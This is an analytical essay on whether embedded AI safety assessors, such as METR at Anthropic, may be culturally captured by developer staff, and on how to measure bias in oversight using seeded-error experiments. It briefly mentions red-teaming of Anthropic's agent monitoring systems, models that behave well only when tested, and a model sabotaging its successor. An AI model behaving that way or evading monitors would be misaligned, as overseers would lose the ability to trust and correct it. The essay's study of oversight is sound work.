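Kwak gives much stronger evidence that financial regulators had ties to banks than of what effect those ties had. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so the lobbyists whom officials met had often done similar jobs themselves. Until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect bank customers. The head of the agency that regulates derivatives said in early 2011 that probably over 90% of the 475 meetings it had held in five months were with large institutions or corporations.

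The closest parallel to embedded AI assessors is bank examiners stationed at large banks. In 2010, staff setting up the new consumer bureau visited one such bank. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the agency that regulated the bank. The story suggests that at least one examiner had come to identify with the bank, but it is a single remark and does not show that the examiner overlooked any problems.

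Regulators may simply have found the banks' arguments convincing. Leading economists argued for freer financial markets, think tanks promoted the idea, and presidents who believed in it appointed like-minded officials. Kwak accepts that all this mattered and claims only that cultural capture probably helped. He adds that people have always been open to such influence, so it cannot by itself explain why regulation loosened when it did. He suggests that its effect grew as finance became more complicated and bankers' pay rose further above regulators'. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that he cannot isolate the effect, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and data on things like whose children attend the same school are hard to find.

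Close ties can also make an overseer better informed. Kwak acknowledges that regulators and firms who deal with each other repeatedly may share information and cooperate in ways that benefit the public. He cites work by Nolan McCarty suggesting that how much an agency learns from a firm's behaviour can depend on how close their preferences are. So if examiners with friends at a bank gave it better marks, they might be biased, or they might have learned that the bank was sound. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare how often the banks they passed later failed with how often banks passed by other examiners did. The failure rate should be lower if the examiners with friends had better information, and the same or higher if they were biased.

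Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when regulators resemble the people they regulate, the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can identify with, the two groups have many social connections, and the questions are technically complex. All of these conditions seem to hold for leading AI developers. A safety assessor is especially likely to share the purpose of a developer that says it exists to make AI safe.

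### Who sits inside the developers

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on every leading AI company to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. He cited supervisors stationed in banks as a precedent. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, had begun work on these terms. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or had commercial value. It would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It wanted evaluators who had expertise in testing advanced models, owned no shares in the company and did not depend on it financially.

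Anthropic supplied the team's six members with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's reports, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The lack of a veto is new, since Anthropic could have blocked or cut any part of an earlier METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It cut nothing, and its comments led METR to make minor changes that did not alter any conclusion. However, that review relied only on the company's internal risk report, so there was less in it to cut.

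OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave), Apollo Research (which tests whether models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before a report appears. Its protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods.

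Transluce, one of the assessors, gives the fullest public account of the terms at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
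| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |
| What the assessor can reveal | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete findings and can also hear disputes. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain those limits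 publicly.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but said that the arrangement did not keep Altman's promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed. These complaints are about access. Fuller access could worsen cultural capture, which is a different problem, because an assessor who can go anywhere in the company will get to know more of its staff.

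### One small community

Concern about cultural capture begins with the claim that assessors and developers' staff belong to the same community. METR has partly acknowledged this. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

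Career histories are further evidence of a shared culture. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the review that Anthropic could have vetoed, used to work on AI alignment at OpenAI. Several of her colleagues were supported by the same few university groups, summer fellowships and charitable funders as some of the developers' safety researchers. Many of Anthropic's safety staff previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. However, the METR staff whose earlier careers are easy to trace mostly came from universities, nonprofits and grant-makers, so they share a community with developers' staff more often than a former employer. Careers are only indirect evidence of what people believe, and members of this community openly disagree about whether companies like Anthropic should be building such models at all.

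Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, but much of that argument concerns money and power. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Coefficient funded the organisation METR split off from, and METR's recent income includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient also funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Gyges also argues that bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic could ask METR to leave.

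Whether or not these points are right, they make cultural capture harder to identify. If METR's reports turned out too favourable, Gyges would have at least three explanations, and the friendships would be only one.

### Staff as the assessors' informants

Shared background matters because assessors get much of their information from the developer's staff rather than from the models. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company provided non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. For its 2026 study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

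The developer's staff also help to decide what the data mean. METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Kwak argues that people fall back on identity, status and relationships when a question is complicated and they have little capacity to work it out themselves. METR had little capacity. Its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, at a company with thousands of employees.

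The least certain part of the argument is whether assessors then give too much weight to what those staff say. The experiments on cola and politics suggest that they might, but nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with AI assessors. The participants in those experiments had little at stake, whereas assessors are paid to be sceptical and gain a reputation by finding faults. But an assessor may have known her informants for years, which could make her trust them more.

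### Would tests and documents correct her?

An assessor can ask a model to write a computer virus instead of taking anyone's word for whether it can. Hard evidence like this can correct her bias, but only if it is very good.

Suppose she wants to know what share of a developer's internal AI agents run under the watch of a monitoring system. Staff say 90%. Her own analysis of incomplete logs says 60%. Assume that the two sources make unrelated errors, and that she wrongly thinks the staff's typical error is half its actual size. (All the numbers are invented.)

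| Typical error of her analysis, compared with the staff's | Best estimate | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 75% | 84% |
| Half as large | 66% | 75% |
| A quarter as large | 62% | 66% |

If the assessor halves the error of her own analysis, her estimate improves but her bias stays at 9 points, because she gives the staff's account less weight but it also deserves less. The bias falls to 4 points only when her analysis is about four times as precise as their account. If she could see every log, she would not need the staff's estimate and the bias would disappear.

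The table is also valid only if the assessor is looking at the right logs. The developer produces most of the documents she reads, and its staff can explain which ones matter. She chooses tests based on what she thinks might go wrong. If she learned this in the same places as the people who built the model, she may leave out the same tests they did, and greater precision on the other tests won't make up for the omission. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one such omission could affect the assessment of both developers. Several assessors from one community may also provide fewer independent opinions than there are assessors.

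Other experts could catch these mistakes, but they often can't see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about the company's research, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about this, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The secrecy may be justified, but it leaves the public relying on the assessor's judgment of evidence that only she and the developer have seen.

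### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR has sometimes clearly disagreed with Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though it had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

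In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR then estimated in its own study that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

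This is good evidence that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public while depending on it for access, since an assessor who always deferred to her hosts would have let the August wording stand. It is weaker evidence against cultural capture, because METR's criticism drew on Anthropic's own private figures. The staff who wrote the private report already thought a factor above 2 was plausible, so METR was correcting Anthropic's public statements more than its staff's beliefs. White's letter says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Amodei had also called on companies to slow down because AI was speeding up AI research, so METR's study supported a worry both sides already had.

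A better test of cultural capture is whether assessors contradict something that the developer's staff sincerely believe. One episode comes closer to that. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Presumably the people who built those systems had thought them more secure than they were. But a successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, whatever ties the assessor has to the developer, and most of an assessor's work, such as judging whether a catastrophe is unlikely, offers no such proof.

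METR's reviews can also change what a developer says. In May 2026, METR published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public report along the lines that the updated review anticipated (METR, 2026). An outsider who criticized the report publicly might not have achieved that. But when an assessor and a developer settle their differences before the final text is public, readers need both versions of the review, which METR provided, to know how far apart the two began.

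### Is there anyone else to ask?

Most people who know how to test an advanced AI model learned it in this community, so an outside assessor may be independent but unable to do the job. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being trained or tested. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

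Assessors who are close to a developer can also learn more about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model, shortly before release, miss some of the worst risks. For example, a model might sabotage its successor while the company is still using the older model internally. The danger may also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. An assessor can hardly learn about these procedures from outside the company, and staff may speak more freely to someone who understands their work.

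Ignorance does little to protect assessors from capture. Kwak describes regulators who could not follow the mathematics of new financial models and had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was wrong and a theory that famous economists supported. The prestige of the theory's supporters could count for more than its merits. An assessor who knew nothing about AI might defer to a developer's researchers even more than one who had been to university with them.

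This objection shows that a good assessment needs insiders, but not that insiders have to do all of it. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities takes expertise in AI, but checking whether a public summary matches the private figures behind it takes much less. A competent accountant or statistician could have seen that 1.97 is close to 2. Even a somewhat less accurate outsider can be useful, because she is less likely to repeat the staff's mistakes. Anthropic also uses other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, which has no obvious roots in the safety community, but gives them less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. METR's greater experience is a good reason for that difference, but it leaves the assessor with close social ties to AI companies' staff seeing the most.

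### Which way the bias would run

An assessor who shares a developer's culture might exaggerate the danger of AI, although critics usually assume she will be too lenient. Many people at METR and Anthropic chose their careers because they think AI could be catastrophic, and an assessor could absorb that outlook. Her colleagues at the developer would be the people least likely to correct her.

Kwak's account allows for this, since identity can pull an overseer in either direction. He contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency. People who seek work at the agency probably want to protect the environment, and some critics accuse it of being captured by environmental groups. On this view, a culturally captured assessor would reach a verdict too close to the beliefs they share with the developer's staff, whether those beliefs are alarming or reassuring.

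The direction of the bias may depend on the question. If an assessor and the developer both think that AI is advancing fast and could soon be dangerous, their shared culture would tend to raise her estimate of how powerful the models are. If both also think that the developer's safety team is able and honest, it would tend to raise her estimate of how well the company is handling those models. She could therefore be too worried about AI in general and too trusting of the company she is assessing.

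METR's findings at Anthropic fit that description, as it judged that research was speeding up sharply and that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But the findings are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that both judgments are correct. The concern about shared culture therefore survives the objection, but the bias becomes harder to correct, because discounting every assessment by the same amount would not work. Someone would have to ask, for each claim, which answer the community would have given before it saw the evidence.

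### Separating culture from money and access

If a series of reports on one developer turned out to be too favourable, the change that would make them more critical would depend on the cause.

| Cause | Change that should make reports more critical |
|---|---|
| Culture | Assessors without ties to the staff take over, on the same terms |
| Money | The assessors' funders no longer have a stake in the developer |
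| Access | The developer loses the power to end or refuse access |

The effect of shared culture is hard to isolate because an assessor's culture, funding and access usually vary together. An assessor from outside the community will often have different funders, and a developer may trust her with fewer records. Comparing METR's work at Anthropic with its work at OpenAI doesn't remove this difficulty, because the two companies give their assessors different access and have different models and safety practices.

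An experiment could hold money and access fixed. Researchers would compile a file on a developer, containing the staff interviews, test results and internal documents that an assessor might see. Assessors with and without ties to the developer would judge the file for the same fee, and their judgments would not affect anyone's future access. If those with ties were still more favourable, neither money nor access could explain the difference. The researchers could also change the developer's name on some copies. If an assessor judged the same file more favourably when it named a company where she has friends, her knowledge of the evidence could not be the reason.

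A study could distinguish bias from better understanding only if some of the claims in the file were false. Assessors who simply know more should accept more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, while assessors who trust the staff too much should accept more of both.

The main obstacle is finding enough assessors. If half of the assessors without ties and 70% of those with ties accepted a given false claim, an experiment with one such claim per person would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR has about 35 employees. Each assessor would therefore have to judge many claims, and the researchers would need to recruit people with similar skills from universities, accounting firms and security companies. Researchers could base a claim on Anthropic's August report by giving an assessor the private estimate and the public sentence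 that summarises it, and asking whether the sentence is a fair summary.

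## How to measure and reduce the bias in oversight

The experiment with a developer's file would show whether assessors accept more false claims from people they know. Researchers could test raters and users of personalised assistants in a similar way. In each case, they would measure the share of errors overseers miss when material comes from a source like them, then subtract the share they miss when the same material comes from a source unlike them. If reviewers at the health information service approve 40% of wrong drafts from a source that resembles them and 30% of the same drafts from one that doesn't, the bias is 10 percentage points.

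### Why trust ratings are not enough

Reviewers' ratings of how far they trust each source are not enough to measure the bias, though they would be easier to collect. A reviewer who rates a similar source higher may be right about it, or may still check its drafts as strictly as anyone else's. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings do not show whether people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

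People's confidence in their own checking is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a new display of an agent's work. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

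In the peer review of scientific papers, ratings can also differ when error detection does not. Researchers have been planting errors in manuscripts since the 1970s. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) describes a trial in which 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal judged a manuscript with five subtle errors. Of those who could see the authors' prestigious names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who could not, but the two groups did not differ in how many errors they detected.

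The reviewers who saw the names apparently noticed as many faults as the others but forgave more of them. A test of overseers therefore has to record their decisions as well as the faults they mention. It should count an error as missed if the overseer approves the material with the error still in it.

### A crossed test with seeded errors

A simple comparison of two sources can confuse the effect of status with the effect of similarity. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A label gave the author's rank as either the lowest level or principal engineer. Reviewers rated both the code and its author higher when the label said principal. If all the reviewers had been principals, this would have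 looked like favouritism towards other principals. But the effect did not differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers, so it was probably deference to rank.

Researchers can separate the two by crossing two groups of overseers with two sources. Group A resembles source A, and group B resembles source B. Everyone judges the same drafts, which are seeded with errors, and only the apparent source varies. The miss rates below are invented.

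| | Source A | Source B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 43% | 27% | 16 points |
| Group B | 33% | 37% | −4 points |

Overseers miss more of source A's errors overall, perhaps because it writes more fluently. Testing only group A would therefore give a bias of 16 points, and testing only group B would give 4. Source A's miss rate minus source B's is 16 points in group A and −4 in group B. The similarity bias is half the difference between these two gaps, (16 − (−4))/2, or 10 points. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of the source depends on who is judging. Averaging across the groups gives the same answer, since overseers miss 40% of errors from the source like them and 30% from the other.

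Researchers could have a chatbot state a view of herbal medicine that only some reviewers share, then show all the reviewers the same drafts. They could also rewrite the drafts in two styles, but other people would then need to check that neither style made the errors easier to see. Each draft should appear with each source equally often, so that no source gets errors that are harder to spot.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of rotation with 32 software practitioners, who reviewed human-written code with or without a label attributing parts of it to AI. They looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex, but did not scan them more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the code to make the task realistic, but did not score whether the reviewers found them. Butler and colleagues analysed only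 ratings and the number of comments. Both experiments come close to the crossed test, but neither measured the errors that reviewers missed.

A test of how well reviewers catch errors needs only one planted error per draft. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 experiments on peer review, describes a fake paper with 23 planted errors that an emergency-medicine journal sent to its own reviewers. The 203 who replied failed to mention 68% of the major errors, but only 15 recommended acceptance. A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to list the rest, so counting the errors she mentions can make her seem more careless than she is.

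Some drafts should contain no error, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every wrong draft. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports a test of eight AI models as code reviewers. The models caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. The three models that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most changes.

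Signal detection theory separates skill from strictness. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to people who make decisions with AI help, distinguishing their sensitivity (how well they tell the two kinds of case apart) from their threshold for accepting evidence. For the reviewers, sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of wrong drafts rejected) − z(share of sound drafts rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Reviewers who reject 60% of wrong drafts and 10% of sound ones from a similar source have a d′ of about 1.5. Suppose they reject 70% of the wrong drafts from a dissimilar source. If they still reject only 10% of its sound drafts, d′ rises to 1.8, which means they are checking that source better. If they reject 16% of its sound drafts, d′ stays at 1.5, and they are merely more suspicious of it. Similarity affects what gets through in both cases, but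 closer checking would help in the first and a change of threshold in the second.

### How many judgments the test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments of wrong drafts. For miss rates of 40% and 30%, this comes to about 355. The 20-point difference in the proposed experiment on assessors needed only about 90, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number required.

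Ten judgments by the same reviewer are not independent, since some reviewers are stricter than others. Medical trials in schools have the same problem, because pupils at the same school tend to be alike. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in a large cluster randomized vaccine trial in schools* gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments from each person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the test needs about 675 judgments from 68 people in each condition. That is 136 people in total, with 34 in each cell of the table.

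A smaller version of the test would have every reviewer judge five wrong drafts from each source. If reviewers differed only in their general strictness, those differences would cancel out, and about 64 people in total would be enough. But the reviewers would be more likely to guess the purpose of the test.

Adding reviewers cannot make up for testing them on too few errors. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026) describes an AI code review result that disappeared after correcting for the 24 runs coming from only eight cases. Similarly, if all 136 reviewers saw the same ten errors, the measured bias might hold only for those ten. Companies that already employ raters could run a test of this size fairly easily, but it would be harder for assessors, since 136 reviewers is nearly four times METR's whole staff.

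### Feedback and warnings

When the truth becomes known, feedback gives an overseer a better basis for trust than similarity, and it has good experimental support. It helped Jaquiery and Yeung's participants choose the accurate advisor. Many of the partisans Zhang and Rand studied changed their minds about which side judged headlines better after seeing a final tally.

When reviewers learn late or never whether their decisions were right, an organisation can give them some feedback by planting mistakes in the work they review and telling them straight away which ones they approved. A reviewer then learns only about mistakes somebody thought to plant. If the people who plant them share her blind spots, her score will overstate how well she catches mistakes.

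Simply warning people about bias seems to do much less. In one trial that Boudreau reviews, a journal told reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest. The reviewers thought these conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them, but their ratings did not change. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain AI systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns of a considerable risk that providers will treat this as just a duty to notify people.

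More elaborate help is also unreliable. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved people's ability to rely on AI advice appropriately in seven, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six.

### Hiding the source

An overseer who doesn't know where material came from cannot favour the source by name. About 18 of the experiments in Boudreau's review tested this in peer review, and some found large effects on reviewers' verdicts. In one, reviewers were sent the same finance manuscript, and 59% of those who saw a Nobel laureate's name recommended acceptance or minor revision, compared with 10% of those who saw his little-known co-author's name and 24% of those who saw no name.

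It is less clear that hiding names helps reviewers find mistakes. At the *British Medical Journal*, 221 reviewers read a paper with eight planted errors and mentioned about two on average, whether or not they knew who had written it. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Reviewers who didn't know who the authors were were also less likely to recommend rejection, so hiding names does not always make reviewers stricter.

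Reviewers can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymized paper. About 26% of the BMJ reviewers who were not told the names identified them anyway, and in an experiment at the *American Economic Review* the figure was 46%. Anonymity was more effective at three computing conferences. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) reports that between 74% and 90% of reviews there contained no correct guess.

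A more serious problem for AI oversight is that the material under review may itself match the reviewer's views. The psychologist Michael Mahoney sent reviewers versions of an anonymous paper that differed in their results. When the results went against the paper's hypothesis, 71% of reviewers noticed a planted contradiction, but only 31% did when the results supported it. These figures are rough because he had only 67 reviewers for five versions. In a later trial, described in Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, reviewers found an average of 0.41 planted errors when a paper reported that a treatment worked and 0.85 when an otherwise identical paper reported no difference.

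Those reviewers were responding to welcome results, not to authors like themselves. But an AI draft that reaches the reader's own conclusion is probably welcome for much the same reason, and hiding the system's name would not change its conclusion. A developer could convert all answers to one neutral style before raters see them, but raters could still favour answers that share their opinions. Hiding the system's identity is also impossible when someone uses a personalised assistant, because she knows what she is talking to.

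### Mixed panels

Opposite biases partly cancel on a mixed panel and in a balanced pool of raters. But adding another reviewer or a second AI judge helps catch more errors only if the new one makes different mistakes from the others.

The ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected show that a varied pool of raters can change which model ranks first, but they don't show that it catches more mistakes. Experiments that added a specialist to a journal's usual reviewers come closer to testing this. At a Spanish medical journal, adding a statistician improved papers by about 5.5 points on a scale of reporting quality, whereas giving reviewers a checklist made almost no difference. Some of the gain may have come simply from having an extra reviewer. When three BMJ journals added librarians, who are experts in literature searches, the reporting in revised papers did not measurably improve. But the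 rejection rate was about 14 percentage points higher, and Boudreau suggests that the librarians may have exposed weaknesses in the worst papers.

Panels of AI models may benefit in the same way. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test in which four models from three families looked for bugs that required knowledge of a particular field. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model family, which suggests that one family can catch what another misses. The test included only five bugs, too few to estimate how often this happens.

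### First judgments before discussion

A varied panel can lose its independence as soon as its members learn one another's opinions. In two grant competitions at Harvard Medical School, reviewers scored proposals and then saw made-up scores attributed to other reviewers. When they changed their own scores, they nearly always moved them towards the made-up ones. They lowered their scores by 0.75 points on average after seeing lower ones, and raised them by 0.43 after seeing higher ones.

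Recording first judgments before any discussion prevents this, and discussion may add less than people expect. In Finland, two panels scored the same 65 grant applications on a six-point scale. When researchers averaged the scores members had given alone, the panels differed by two points or more on 14% of applications. After each panel discussed the applications and agreed on scores, the panels differed by that much on 26%. Another measure of agreement showed no difference between the two methods, and neither measure shows which scores were more accurate.

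Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets with known correct answers, on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes, to compare two ways of combining people with AI. In one, a person saw the AI system's advice before making a final decision. In the other, the person and the system judged separately, and a second person, who had not seen the advice, decided whenever the two disagreed. Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

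The gain came entirely from cases where the AI system was right. When it was wrong, separate judgments were about 12 points less accurate than those of people who had seen its advice. If the first person made the same mistake as the system, the procedure accepted it without further checks. If the first person was right, the tiebreaker still sided with the system 53% of the time, presumably because those questions were hard for people too. This is a serious drawback for an overseer whose main task is to catch rare but dangerous errors. She could reduce it by also sending some agreed answers for checking.

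A person can also keep her first judgment separate from what she learns later. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) studied a computer science conference that hid authors' names until reviewers had submitted their first reviews, then revealed the names and let reviewers make changes. An embedded assessor could write down what she concludes from the logs before she interviews the staff who produced them. If she later changed her mind, she would have to explain which new evidence had persuaded her. But this would not remove any favourable view of the developer that she held before she opened the logs.

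### Rotation and assigned critics

Rotating assessors limits familiarity, since an assessor who moves on after a year has less time to befriend the developer's staff. In financial auditing, US rules already require the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to step down after five years. But a departing AI assessor takes with her what she has learned about the system, such as which logs are incomplete and which monitors staff tend to ignore. Her replacement will depend more on the developer's staff for this knowledge, which could increase their influence. Rotation also won't remove a shared outlook if the replacement comes from the same small community.

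The balance of these effects for AI assessors is unknown. To gather some evidence, the outgoing and incoming assessors could overlap for a month and separately judge the same claims, including a few false ones. If the outgoing assessor accepted more of the false claims, she may have grown too trusting. If the newcomer did, the loss of knowledge is probably the bigger problem.

An assigned critic's job is to argue against whatever the panel is inclined to believe, so he can object without seeming disloyal. But he may object only for show. His objections are evidence against a claim only if he objects to false claims more often than true ones. For example, if he objects to 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones, an objection triples the odds that a claim is false, whereas if he objects to 90% of both, it leaves the odds unchanged.

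The critic's colleagues may learn to ignore empty objections, but the Harvard experiments suggest that they may also give in to them. Reviewers there lowered their scores in response to made-up low ratings. A panel would therefore do better to ask its critic for specific faults that others can check. It could also include him in the seeded-error test, to see whether he helps the panel reject more false claims without rejecting more true ones.

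### Distrusting a source because it is similar

An organisation that measured a 10-point bias might tell its reviewers to be wary of sources like themselves. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts from a similar source are wrong. At the rates used earlier, reviewers would approve 40 wrong drafts and reject 90 sound ones. If they became as suspicious of this source as of the dissimilar one, without getting better at spotting errors, they would approve 30 wrong drafts and reject about 140 sound ones. They would catch ten more errors but reject about 50 more sound drafts. The warning would be worthwhile only if approving a wrong draft does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, which is plausible for advice about blood thinners but not for wedding speeches.

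Reviewers whose expertise is closest to a piece of work can also be its harshest critics. In a grant competition for medical research, Boudreau and co-workers assigned reviewers at random and measured how closely each one's publications matched each proposal. The closest reviewers gave scores nearly a point lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and co-workers argue that closer experts notice more flaws. Shared expertise differs from friendship or a shared outlook, but the three often go together among AI safety researchers. Excluding every assessor with a background like the staff's could therefore remove the people best able to find flaws in their work.

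The law may also encourage overcorrection. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* warns that measures against automation bias could lead overseers to discount AI outputs too much, and that providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage this, to make sure they comply. Repeating the crossed test after any change would reveal overcorrection, because reviewers would reject more sound drafts from the source that resembles them than from the other.
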